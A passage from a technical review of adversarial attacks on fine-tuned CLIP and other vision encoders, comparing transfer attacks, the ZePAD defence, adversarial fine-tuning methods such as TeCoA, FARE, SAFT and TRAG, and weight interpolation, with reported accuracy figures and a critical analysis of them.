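Zheng and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures include images that the classifier got wrong without any attack. Among images classified correctly before the attack, DTA's average success rates are about 92% for full fine-tuning and 94% for each of the lighter methods. The correction matters more for weak attacks. Under Ban and Dong's attack, fully fine-tuned DINO encoders misclassify 23% of images, but they misclassify about 12% without the attack, and it causes errors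 on only 13% of the images they had classified correctly.

On the ten-class datasets, many of DTA's figures are close to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. This is what one would expect from an attack that destroys the features without moving them toward any particular target.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that LoRA and AdaptFormer leave models more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does, because they change the public encoder's features very little. They compared features from the eighth layer of the public and adapted encoders and found them more alike after LoRA or AdaptFormer than after full fine-tuning. The features were also more alike for attacked images than for clean ones, so the damage to the public encoder's features carried over to the adapted encoder.

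For DTA, though, the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA is only 2.1 points, and the order is reversed with AugReg encoders. DINO encoders on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), account for 1.9 of those points. On SVHN, their error rate was 37.09% after full fine-tuning and 78.00% with LoRA. On the other eight datasets, it averaged 96.2% after full fine-tuning and 96.9% with LoRA.

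Individual results may also vary a lot. The paper's main results list an 89.88% error rate for DTA on SVHN against a fully fine-tuned AugReg ViT-Base, but its separate comparison of model sizes lists 71.15% for what appears to be the same setup.

The two weaker attacks support the conclusion better, with gaps of 3 to 16 points between full fine-tuning and the lighter methods. So does a test on an encoder that other researchers had adversarially pretrained. There, all the attacks stayed below 30% against full fine-tuning and below 45% against LoRA, and LoRA did almost ten points worse at similar clean accuracy. On this evidence, full fine-tuning gives some protection against a perturbation computed on the public copy, but a strong attack usually still succeeds.

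### CLIP encoders inside larger systems

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, computed perturbations on CLIP itself, using a public ViT-B/16 or ConvNeXt-L encoder and ε = 8/255. The perturbations again turned each patch's features away from their clean direction. They then tested these perturbations on more than 20 systems that use CLIP to outline or detect objects, write captions or answer questions about images.

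Attacks on FC-CLIP, which outlines objects, did much more damage when the attacker used the same encoder as the model. With a ConvNeXt-L encoder, FC-CLIP scored 57.0 on clean images, where 100 means perfect overlap with the true outlines. Perturbations made on the public ConvNeXt-L lowered the score to 0.9, while those made on ViT-B/16 lowered it to 24.8. LLaVA, which connects a CLIP ViT-L/14 to a language model, was harder to disrupt. Perturbations made on ViT-B/16 reduced the share of questions it answered correctly from 54.1% to 37.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that such systems often guess from the wording of a question and so depend less on the image.

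One of their side experiments bears directly on fine-tuning. They computed perturbations on three encoders with the same ConvNeXt-L architecture and applied them to seven outlining systems built on CLIP. Averaged over the systems, the scores were:

| Encoder used to compute the attack | Average score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 53.0 |
| CLIP, trained on LAION data | 11.2 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 10.8 |
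| Trained only on ImageNet labels | 31.1 |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet did not make the encoder a worse source of perturbations. If it had replaced the features that CLIP models share, the score would probably have been closer to the 31.1 of the encoder that never had CLIP training. This is the best evidence in these studies that a CLIP encoder keeps its inherited weaknesses through fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned encoder was the source of the perturbations here, while in a real attack it would be the target, and success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other.

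### Choosing the wrong answer

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose which class the classifier predicts, unlike attacks that only move features away from their clean values. The attacker picks an image of the desired class and pushes the features of other images towards its features. Any head, linear or not, gives two images with identical features the same label, whatever classes the head uses, but in practice the match is only approximate. Lei and colleagues train a network to generate a separate perturbation for each image, using a loss that adds the distance between the two images' features to a penalty for visible changes.

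The tests used CLIP ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Animals-10, apparently with trained heads on the frozen encoder, as in the main experiments. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label to between 89% and almost 100% of the images, depending on the generator's training images. The lowest single result was 67.67%, for a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and used on Animals-10. The paper does not appear to give a value for ε, so these rates can't be compared with those of other attacks on ViT-B/32.

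Lei and colleagues also fine-tuned six ResNet-18 encoders on STL-10 and attacked them with perturbations made for the public versions. Average targeted success was at least 99% for five encoders and 84% for the sixth, which was pretrained with ReSSL. Success against the ReSSL encoder was almost 100% when it was frozen. Lei and colleagues attribute the high rates to how little the weights change during fine-tuning. The choice of task may have helped the attacks, because the encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10, which has almost the same classes as STL-10. Fine-tuning on a less similar task might change an encoder more.

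### Hard to hit by transfer is not the same as robust

When a transferred perturbation fails, a different perturbation of the same size may still work. Inkawhich and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with text prompts on ImageNet-20, using perturbations of size 16/255. The model kept 73.7% accuracy against perturbations computed on ViT-L/14 and 1.6% against those computed on ViT-B/32 itself. The transfer test alone would give an attack success rate of 18%, when the actual rate is at least 98%.

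The first-order formula from the theory section shows how fine-tuning could produce the same illusion. Let v be the gradient of the adapted model's margin. A white-box attacker can lower the margin by ε‖v‖₁. Suppose all entries of v have the same magnitude and a transferred perturbation moves a share p of the pixel values in the right direction. The remaining values work against the attack, and the margin falls by only

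$$(2p-1)\,\varepsilon\,\lVert v\rVert_1$$

With p = 0.6, the transferred attack has a fifth of the white-box effect. An attacker who relies on transfer would need a perturbation five times as large, even though the smallest perturbation that fools the model would be unchanged. Fine-tuning only has to change the signs of the gradient to cause this.

The finding about LoRA concerns attackers who have only the public encoder. Li and colleagues' white-box tests do not suggest that full fine-tuning is more robust than LoRA once the attacker has the adapted weights.

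### A defence for pretrained encoders

The same distinction decides how much to make of a defence called ZePAD, which Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, designed against attacks computed on a public encoder. It combines three encoders, each with its own head. Two are public encoders with different pretraining, which the defender fine-tunes adversarially. The defender trains the third from scratch on clean local images. If m is the highest class probability that a branch outputs, its vote has a weight proportional to

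$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

A branch with m = 0.9 therefore counts six times as much as one with m = 0.5. The idea is that the clean-trained branch will be most confident on ordinary images and the adversarially trained branches on attacked ones.

Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD on ResNet-18 encoders rather than CLIP, mainly with AdvEncoder at ε = 10/255. The baseline is a single frozen encoder with a trained head. The results below are averages over 11 pretraining methods, all applied to CIFAR-10 images.

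| Task | Clean, baseline | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, baseline | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | 22.41% | 78.27% |
| STL-10 | 82.63% | 82.51% | 52.03% | 73.13% |
| SVHN | 66.41% | 94.59% | 13.11% | 86.97% |

These gains are large and come with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but they are not all due to greater robustness. On SVHN, the baseline classifies house numbers using frozen features learned from animals and vehicles, while ZePAD includes an encoder trained on SVHN. That encoder improves clean accuracy, and the attacker has never had a copy of it.

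An ablation on Animals-10 with a DINO encoder separates the effect of combining encoders from that of adversarial training. The baseline kept 35.46% accuracy under attack. Combining three encoders without adversarial training raised this to 59.40%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 74.71%. About 60% of the improvement came from extra encoders that the attack was not designed for.

In the paper's "white-box" test, the attacker knows both encoders in the adversarially trained part. ZePAD kept 89.10% accuracy on SVHN and 80.05% on CIFAR-10. But the attacks were again AdvEncoder and similar methods that ignore the heads, and none followed the gradient of the combined prediction, as a standard white-box attack would. Accuracy on four of the six datasets was higher than against the less informed attacker, which suggests that the attacks made little use of the additional access, although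 the two tests used different encoder pairs.

An attack on the whole system could exploit the voting rule. Suppose it makes the clean-trained branch 99% sure of a wrong class, while the other two branches each give the correct class a probability of 60%. The clean-trained branch then gets 73% of the total weight, and the system gives the wrong answer although two of its three encoders are right. White-box attacks routinely make clean-trained networks confident in the wrong class. Running AutoAttack against all three branches and the vote together would show how much of the 86.97% on SVHN is real robustness.

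## Adversarial fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning on clean images left CLIP about as easy to fool as before at the perturbation sizes that researchers usually test. Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains on perturbed images, makes CLIP much harder to fool but usually lowers accuracy on clean images, especially for classes outside the training set. The gain in robustness and the loss of accuracy both vary with the training loss.

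### The training loop

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest loss when every image carries its worst perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the first section, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate:

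1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Run a few steps of PGD against the current weights to find a perturbation for each image.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and change the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.
4. Take the next batch and attack again, because old perturbations may no longer fool the changed weights.

With k attack steps, each update needs about k + 1 forward and backward passes through the encoder, compared with one in clean training. The extra compute is manageable for CLIP because the fine-tuning set is small. Schlarmann and colleagues went through ImageNet's 1.28 million images twice with ten attack steps, or about 28 million passes. OpenAI's original training took 12.8 billion, so the fine-tuning adds about 0.2%, as Schlarmann and colleagues report.

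### TeCoA: keep perturbed images close to their class text

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It retrains the image encoder and leaves the text encoder alone. For a perturbed image of class y, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{\tau f_\theta(x+\delta)\cdot g(t_y)}}{\sum_{k} e^{\tau f_\theta(x+\delta)\cdot g(t_k)}}$$

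Suppose a photo of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 with "a photo of a cat", and τ is 100. With only these two classes, the loss is 0.007. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.26 and 0.28, the loss rises to 2.1, and the weight update moves the perturbed image's embedding back towards the embedding of the dog text.

This loss, though called "contrastive", is the cross-entropy of the text-prompt head. Training with it differs from ordinary adversarial training on labels only in the source of the class weights. A new head starts with weights unrelated to the text embeddings, so the encoder can learn to fit that head and still lose its match with text. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defences for CLIP-type models, says this is why standard adversarial training destroys zero-shot classification.

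Mao and colleagues tried different losses with both full fine-tuning of the image encoder and visual prompt tuning, which freezes the encoder and learns an extra input for it. Visual prompt tuning worked better when the loss didn't use text, and full fine-tuning worked better when it did. A plausible reason is that full fine-tuning can do more damage to the match between images and text if the loss doesn't protect it, but can gain more robustness if the loss does. The best version raised average accuracy under attack by more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 datasets that TeCoA had not trained on.

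That gain was shown for small perturbations. The original TeCoA was trained at ε = 1/255 with only two PGD steps, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which proposes a competing method, objected that the evidence for TeCoA covered only extremely small perturbations.

### FARE: keep perturbed images close to where they were

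Schlarmann and colleagues criticise TeCoA for training against a fixed list of ImageNet classes. If a perturbed dog still lies closest to the dog text, the loss is low even when its embedding has moved a long way, and prompts outside the list, such as the names of car models, may no longer fit. Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. Writing e(x) for the image embedding before normalisation and e₀ for the original encoder, the loss is

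$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert e_\theta(x+\delta)-e_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The attack moves the image's features as far as it can from the original encoder's features for the clean image, and the update then trains the encoder to reduce that distance. The attack is close to that of Inkawhich and colleagues, which also ignores the head, but here it generates training examples. When training begins, the encoder being trained is identical to the original, so the distance at the clean image is zero. PGD has no gradient to follow there and needs a random starting point.

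A low FARE loss also protects the text-prompt head. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine between an image and any text changes by at most

$$\frac{2}{\lVert e_0(x)\rVert_2}\,\lVert e_\theta(x)-e_0(x)\rVert_2$$

The proof also holds when the fine-tuned encoder receives a perturbed image. If the distance between its embedding of that image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean image is small compared with the gaps between the class scores, both encoders predict the same class, whatever the class list.

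### TeCoA and FARE on the same encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues used both methods to train CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, with the improved recipe of ten PGD steps, and tested the resulting encoders with text prompts. They attacked these encoders with the same two AutoAttack components they had used on the original encoder. "Unseen" is the average over 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Unseen, clean | Unseen, 2/255 | Unseen, 4/255 |
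|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The original encoder misclassifies every ImageNet image when attacked at 2/255. After training with either method, it classifies about half or more of them correctly under attack. No clean fine-tuning result is close to this under a comparable attack.

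TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training. It raises clean accuracy there from 74.9% to 80.2%, although clean fine-tuning of the same architecture at a higher resolution reached 86.2%. On unseen datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy at each perturbation size used in training. The largest losses are on specialised tasks. On photos of car models, TeCoA trained at 2/255 fell from 77.9% to 50.1%, while FARE fell to 70.5%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, both fell from 62.6% to about 26%.

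At 2/255, the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at that perturbation size have almost the same robust accuracy on unseen datasets. FARE classifies more images correctly without an attack, but the attack succeeds on 36% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 27% for TeCoA. These percentages are calculated from the average accuracies.

PCAM, a two-class set of medical images, also distorts the comparison at 4/255. FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on its clean images and 50.2% under both attacks, as if it gave nearly every image the same label. No perturbation can lower the accuracy of such a classifier. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% at 4/255 and TeCoA 30.9%, so FARE's half-point lead shrinks to 0.1 points.

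### What a new head inherits from a robust encoder

All of these results use text prompts. For a linear head on e(x), the FARE loss gives a simple guarantee. Let m_j be the margin that the head had on the original encoder's clean features. Under attack, the margin on the FARE encoder is at least

$$m_j-\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2\,\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$$

A user could therefore train a probe on the original CLIP, swap in the FARE encoder, and keep using the same probe with some robustness. The guarantee doesn't extend to a probe on the raw features u(x), because the loss uses only the projected features.

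Published attacks on linear probes over TeCoA or FARE encoders are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's CLIP encoder without retraining the other components. On a captioning test, LLaVA with the original encoder scored 115.5 on clean images and 4.0 under attack at 2/255. With FARE trained at 2/255, it scored 109.9 and 53.6, and with TeCoA, 98.4 and 44.2. LLaVA therefore gained much of the new encoders' robustness even though its other components had not been trained with them. It scored higher with FARE, which had stayed closer to the original encoder, than with TeCoA.

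The robust encoders also resisted perturbations made for the original CLIP. Perturbing captioning images at 4/255 to fool LLaVA with its original encoder reduced that system's score to 3.1, but LLaVA with the FARE encoder still scored 115.5 on the same images. White-box attacks also do much less damage to the FARE encoder, so failed transfer doesn't fully explain its higher score.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared linear probes with full fine-tuning in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. Their robust encoders are ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained adversarially at 4/255, not CLIP models. They adapted two transformers, a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-B, on clean or perturbed images. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

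| Encoder | What was trained | Training images | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Linear probe | Clean | 89.57% / 19.87% | 82.85% / 32.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | Everything | Clean | 97.58% / 9.57% | 80.02% / 6.41% |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear probe | Perturbed | 84.42% / 35.81% | 79.35% / 48.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | Everything | Perturbed | 89.32% / 51.62% | 71.01% / 36.68% |
| Swin-B | Linear probe | Clean | 90.33% / 21.91% | 85.01% / 47.10% |
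| Swin-B | Everything | Clean | 98.66% / 0.92% | 87.89% / 0.16% |
| Swin-B | Linear probe | Perturbed | 84.16% / 37.30% | 81.79% / 54.47% |
| Swin-B | Everything | Perturbed | 93.02% / 59.12% | 77.35% / 49.13% |

Full fine-tuning on clean images removed most of the robustness that the encoders started with, and anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded robust encoder this way should expect a similar loss. On Caltech-256, the attack succeeded on 92% of the images that the fully fine-tuned ViT had classified correctly, compared with 61% for the linear probe. For Swin, the rates were 99.8% with full fine-tuning and 45% with the probe.

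Training the ViT's probe on perturbed images instead of clean ones added about 16 points of robust accuracy on each dataset with the same frozen encoder, so the choice of head affects robust accuracy here too. This matches the result of the earlier two-feature example under its weaker attack.

PGD probably overstates the robustness of the probes. In the CIFAR-10 tests at 8/255, the adversarially trained Swin probe's accuracy fell from 37.30% under PGD to 26.6% under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained full model's fell only from 59.12% to 54.9%. On Caltech-256, where Hua and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 4/255, the probe kept a small lead over the full model, 65.7% to 62.6%.

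Whether adversarial fine-tuning works better on a linear probe or the full model seems to depend on how well the frozen features suit the task. Across 51 models and five datasets, the better a clean probe did relative to clean full fine-tuning, the better the adversarial probe tended to do relative to adversarial full fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.896.

Hua and colleagues then used the adversarial probe's weights as the starting head for adversarial full fine-tuning, much as Kumar and colleagues had recommended for clean training. Swin's average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% with a random head to 57.0%. Most of the gain came from Stanford Dogs, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 73.5%. But the probe alone had scored 73.5% there, with the same clean accuracy, so full fine-tuning seems to have added nothing on that dataset. The average gain on the other four datasets was about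 three points.

### Starting from an encoder that is not robust

Hua and colleagues also started adversarial training from ordinary encoders, including a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data. Training and testing both used ε = 8/255, and every model had a trained head instead of text prompts. The table again gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

| Starting encoder | What was trained | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
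|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Linear probe | 74.88% / 0.00% | 26.06% / 0.54% |
| CLIP | LoRA and head | 69.43% / 41.01% | 4.86% / 4.86% |
| CLIP | Everything | 78.53% / 45.26% | 37.16% / 5.29% |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | Linear probe | 52.99% / 0.21% | 53.80% / 0.50% |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | LoRA and head | 82.42% / 47.68% | 1.01% / 1.07% |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | Everything | 87.91% / 50.45% | 52.82% / 25.91% |

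The probe results help show how much a head chosen for robustness could gain on CLIP's own features, which the learned-prompt experiments left open. At 8/255, training the head on perturbed images greatly reduced clean accuracy and left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.00%. The same procedure on the robust ViT gave 35.81%. A robust head may still help at perturbations well below 1/255, where half the images survive with standard prompts, but these tests don't cover that range.

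Hua and colleagues conclude that a robust starting point is critical and that pretraining on more data, as CLIP did, doesn't replace it. Their results support this more strongly for Caltech-256, which has 14,649 training images, than for CIFAR-10, which has several times as many. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning from CLIP ended only six points below the robust start under attack, though eleven points below it on clean images.

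Some of the failures also seem to come from training breaking down rather than from encoders being unable to become robust. The LoRA model built on CLIP scored 4.86% on Caltech-256 both with and without the attack, as a classifier would if it always predicted the same fairly common class.

TeCoA and FARE also start from CLIP, and both succeed. They train on over a million images with ε of at most 4/255. Neither starts with a random head, since TeCoA uses text prompts that already classify well and FARE needs no head. Adversarial fine-tuning can therefore work from a non-robust encoder, but a non-robust start seems to make it much harder when the dataset is small, the perturbations are large and the head is untrained.

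### Training against several descriptions at once

TeCoA generates its attacks against a single phrasing for each class. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such attacks still work when the text changes. The researchers perturbed images of six animal classes to make them less similar to "a photo of a" plus the class name. This worked for every image, but only 64.8% became less similar to more detailed descriptions written by a language model, such as one comparing a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill. The share fell to 28.6% when the comparison also used separate crops of the image.

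These figures measure similarity to the correct class, not accuracy. An attack can succeed even when that similarity rises, if similarity to a wrong class rises more. An attacker who knows the richer descriptions can also attack them directly. The result is another case of a perturbation failing to transfer, here between heads instead of encoders, and doesn't show that longer descriptions protect CLIP.

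Zhang and colleagues use it to improve the training images. Their method, SAFT, works as follows:

1. A language model, or a model that also sees example images, writes several descriptions of each class.
2. CLIP's text encoder ranks them by similarity to the class name, and the five closest stay. This removes inventions such as a dog with wings.
3. PGD lowers the average similarity between the image and the five descriptions.
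4. The encoder trains on the result, by default with the loss of TGA-ZSR.

The averaging in step 3 is simpler than it sounds. For M descriptions of one class,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x)\cdot g(t_m) = f(x)\cdot\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g(t_m)\right)$$

Attacking the heads from all five prompts at once is the same as attacking one head whose weight for each class is the mean of that class's five prompt embeddings. Radford and colleagues build their 80-prompt heads in nearly the same way.

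Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255 and compared SAFT with two methods from the section on clean fine-tuning. PMG-AFT, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, extends TeCoA with supervision from the original CLIP to keep the encoder from overfitting the training set. TGA-ZSR, by Yu and colleagues, is designed to keep the encoder's attention on the image regions that match the class text. The averages below cover 15 datasets not used for training, and the attacks also use ε = 1/255.

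| Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08% | 26.00% | 23.64% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42% | 27.54% | 26.69% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58% | 31.50% | 28.89% |
| SAFT | 55.27% | 35.35% | 30.06% |

SAFT leads TGA-ZSR by 3.85 points under PGD but by only 1.17 under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of about one point between training runs for the PGD average, so the smaller lead may be due to chance. They also report a lead of 7.5 points under the CW attack, but CW was a weaker test than AutoAttack, since SAFT scores much higher under it (37.45%).

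Other results raise doubts about whether richer text causes the gain. Averaged over three datasets, SAFT beat TGA-ZSR under PGD by 6.4 points with the template TGA-ZSR was trained on, and by at most 7.0 points with any of 12 other templates. If SAFT mainly taught the encoder to handle changes in wording, its lead should have grown more with the other templates. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet instead, PMG-AFT had the highest robust accuracy, while SAFT's clean accuracy was eight to nine points higher.

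### Which directions to protect

The most recent large comparison comes from Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They look at how far training and attack together move the normalised embedding from its original place,

$$\Delta = f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)$$

and treat existing methods as different ways of penalising this movement. FARE penalises it equally in every direction. Methods that match the original CLIP's class probabilities, as PMG-AFT does, penalise movement along the difference between two class texts, with a weight equal to the product of the two probabilities. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.09 gets a weight of 0.081, while a pair with 0.001 each gets one millionth. Such a penalty concentrates on the classes that seem plausible for the image and largely ignores the rest of the space.

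Their method, TRAG, asks the text encoder which directions matter. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, it computes how the text embedding responds to small changes in the word vectors that go into the encoder. Directions in which the text embedding moves easily get a larger penalty, on the assumption that they carry differences in meaning. For each training image, TRAG averages these penalties over the class names, giving more weight to names that the original CLIP finds fitting. The result is a matrix M_x, and the training loss is

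$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \lambda\,\Delta^{\top} M_x\,\Delta$$

Measurements on ViT-B/32 at 2/255 support the idea that direction matters more than distance. For the FARE encoder, the average ‖Δ‖² was 0.161 on clean images and 0.194 under attack. The attack added little distance, yet FARE kept only 39.7% of the original CLIP's correct answers. The TRAG encoder had a larger average under attack, 0.271, but kept 46.3%.

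By the same numbers, the guarantee behind FARE is weak in practice. A squared distance of 0.194 means a distance of about 0.44, and a text-prompt score could change by that much. With τ around 100, a gap of 0.44 between two scores would give odds of about 10¹⁹ to 1, so hardly any image has a margin large enough for the theorem to cover. FARE's robustness must therefore come from the directions in which the attack fails to move the features, as well as from how little it moves them.

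### Accuracy by perturbation size

Cui and colleagues trained a separate ViT-B/32 on ImageNet for each perturbation size and tested it at that perturbation size. They used the same two AutoAttack components as Schlarmann and colleagues, with 20 steps each. The figures are clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. *AGFT* (2026) trains on the original CLIP's class probabilities instead of labels.

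| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.31% / 38.43% | 49.20% / 26.33% | 37.45% / 13.95% |
| PMG-AFT | 59.58% / 42.72% | 54.08% / 31.99% | 42.01% / 17.59% |
| FARE | 61.90% / 38.66% | 57.09% / 29.34% | 47.74% / 17.88% |
| TGA-ZSR | 58.37% / 37.66% | 52.57% / 29.32% | 43.86% / 18.71% |
| AGFT | 60.94% / 43.18% | 56.35% / 33.60% | 48.97% / 21.41% |
| TRAG | 63.66% / 44.39% | 59.60% / 35.09% | 54.55% / 22.18% |

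The original CLIP averages 65.60% accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning for robustness at 1/255 lowers this by about two points with TRAG and nine with TeCoA. At 4/255, the drops are eleven and 28 points. Training against larger perturbations also doesn't fully offset the stronger attack. Even when TRAG is trained at the same perturbation size as the attack, the attack success rate rises from about 30% at 1/255 to 41% at 2/255 and 59% at 4/255.

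TeCoA's 38.43% at 1/255 is consistent with the gain of over 31 points that Mao and colleagues reported, since AutoAttack at this size reduces the original encoder's accuracy to almost zero. TeCoA's other figures may be too low. Each method kept its own training settings, and TeCoA took 24.5 minutes per pass over ImageNet, compared with 90.6 for FARE. That ratio, 0.27, is what we would expect if TeCoA used two attack steps and FARE used ten, so TeCoA probably ran with its original, weaker recipe. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* switched TeCoA to the ten-step recipe because the original is weaker. It also warns that TGA-ZSR's settings, which were made for TinyImageNet, work poorly on ImageNet.

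At 2/255, TRAG is 5.75 points more robust than FARE. But when Cui and colleagues replaced only the new penalty with an equal penalty in all directions, robust accuracy was 34.44%, just 0.65 points lower. Most of the improvement over FARE therefore comes from the rest of the training procedure, which includes a loss on ImageNet labels that FARE doesn't have. Part of the lead also comes from ImageNet itself. On the 15 unseen datasets, TRAG is about one point more robust than AGFT and 1.7 points more accurate than FARE on clean images.

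*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean gain of 6.4% over FARE at 1/255 under 20-step PGD. This gain might shrink under AutoAttack, since SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR fell by more than two thirds when AutoAttack replaced PGD.

Larger encoders are harder to fool after adversarial training, though not before it, and size helps more than most changes of method. With TRAG at 2/255, robust accuracy was 35.09% for ViT-B/32, 39.08% for ViT-B/16 and 49.54% for ViT-L/14, whose clean accuracy was 70.78%. The 30% attack success rate against ViT-L/14 is among the best results for CLIP at this attack strength, though the full AutoAttack could lower its robust accuracy somewhat.

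Raising λ keeps more clean accuracy but gives up some robustness. Each new value requires another training run, which takes about four hours on two consumer graphics cards for ViT-B/32. Averaging the robust weights with the original ones would adjust the balance without another run.

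## Experiments with weight interpolation

Weight interpolation needs two models with the same architecture, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than either of them. The method became popular for CLIP as a way to preserve accuracy under distribution shift. Experiments with adversarially trained weights came later, and few results for CLIP have been published so far.

### Interpolating between original and fine-tuned CLIP

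Wortsman and colleagues call their method WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. Let θ₀ be the weights of CLIP with its text-prompt head and θ₁ the weights after clean fine-tuning. The interpolated model is

$$f\big(x;\,(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1\big)$$

If fine-tuning changed only the head, the two encoders are identical, so the formula averages only the heads. The table shows the results at α = 0.5 for the ViT-L/14 encoder at 336 pixels, with ImageNet as the task.

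| What fine-tuning changed | Test images | α = 0 | α = 1 | Halfway between the two | Interpolated, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 80.9% | 83.7% |
| Head only | Five natural shifts | 73.4% | 72.6% | 73.0% | 75.9% |
| Everything | ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 81.4% | 86.8% |
| Everything | Five natural shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 76.9% |

The halfway column is a useful baseline because keeping both models and tossing a coin to choose one for each image gives the same expected accuracy without averaging weights. Under attack, the expected robust accuracy of this method is at least the average of the two models' robust accuracies, provided the attacker must choose one perturbation before the coin toss. Weight interpolation is therefore only interesting where its accuracy is above the straight line between the two models' accuracies.

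With full fine-tuning, the midpoint between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights (α = 0.5) was more accurate than either endpoint on both clean and shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy was on or above the straight line between the endpoints' accuracies for every α, on ImageNet and on each of the five shifts. Choosing the best α separately for each reported figure raised the results only to 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% on average across the shifts. On seven datasets, including ImageNet, the midpoint was between 0.6 and 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the fully fine-tuned model.

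Interpolation doesn't always help. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) interpolated between the original CLIP and nine versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, then tested the mixtures on ImageNet-A. For some of the nine, no mixture did better than the original. Interpolating one layer at a time traced the failures to particular layers. Setting a random half of the weights in those layers to zero before interpolating prevented the collapse in performance.

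None of these results measures accuracy under attack, including the midpoint's 79.9% on ImageNet-A after full fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the interpolated models. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the original ViT-B/32 encoder and one fine-tuned on clean images both had almost no robust accuracy with text prompts. A mixture of two such encoders would be useful at that perturbation size only if it were far more robust than either one.

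### Averaging two heads on one frozen encoder

The head-only case can be worked out exactly. Two linear heads that read the same features produce scores that are linear in their weights, so averaging the weights averages the scores:

$$s_k^{(\alpha)}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,s_k^{(0)}(x)+\alpha\,s_k^{(1)}(x)$$

The margins average in the same way. If both heads classify an image correctly, then under any perturbation too small to fool either head, both still give the correct class a positive margin over every other class. The weighted average of these margins is also positive, so the averaged head is correct too. The smallest perturbation that fools the averaged head is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the perturbations needed to fool the two original heads. This holds for any encoder, however nonlinear, and for heads with biases.

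The first-order formula from the theory section shows when the average does better than that. Write m₀ and m₁ for the two margins over one rival, and v₀ and v₁ for their gradients with respect to the pixels. The perturbation size needed for that rival is about

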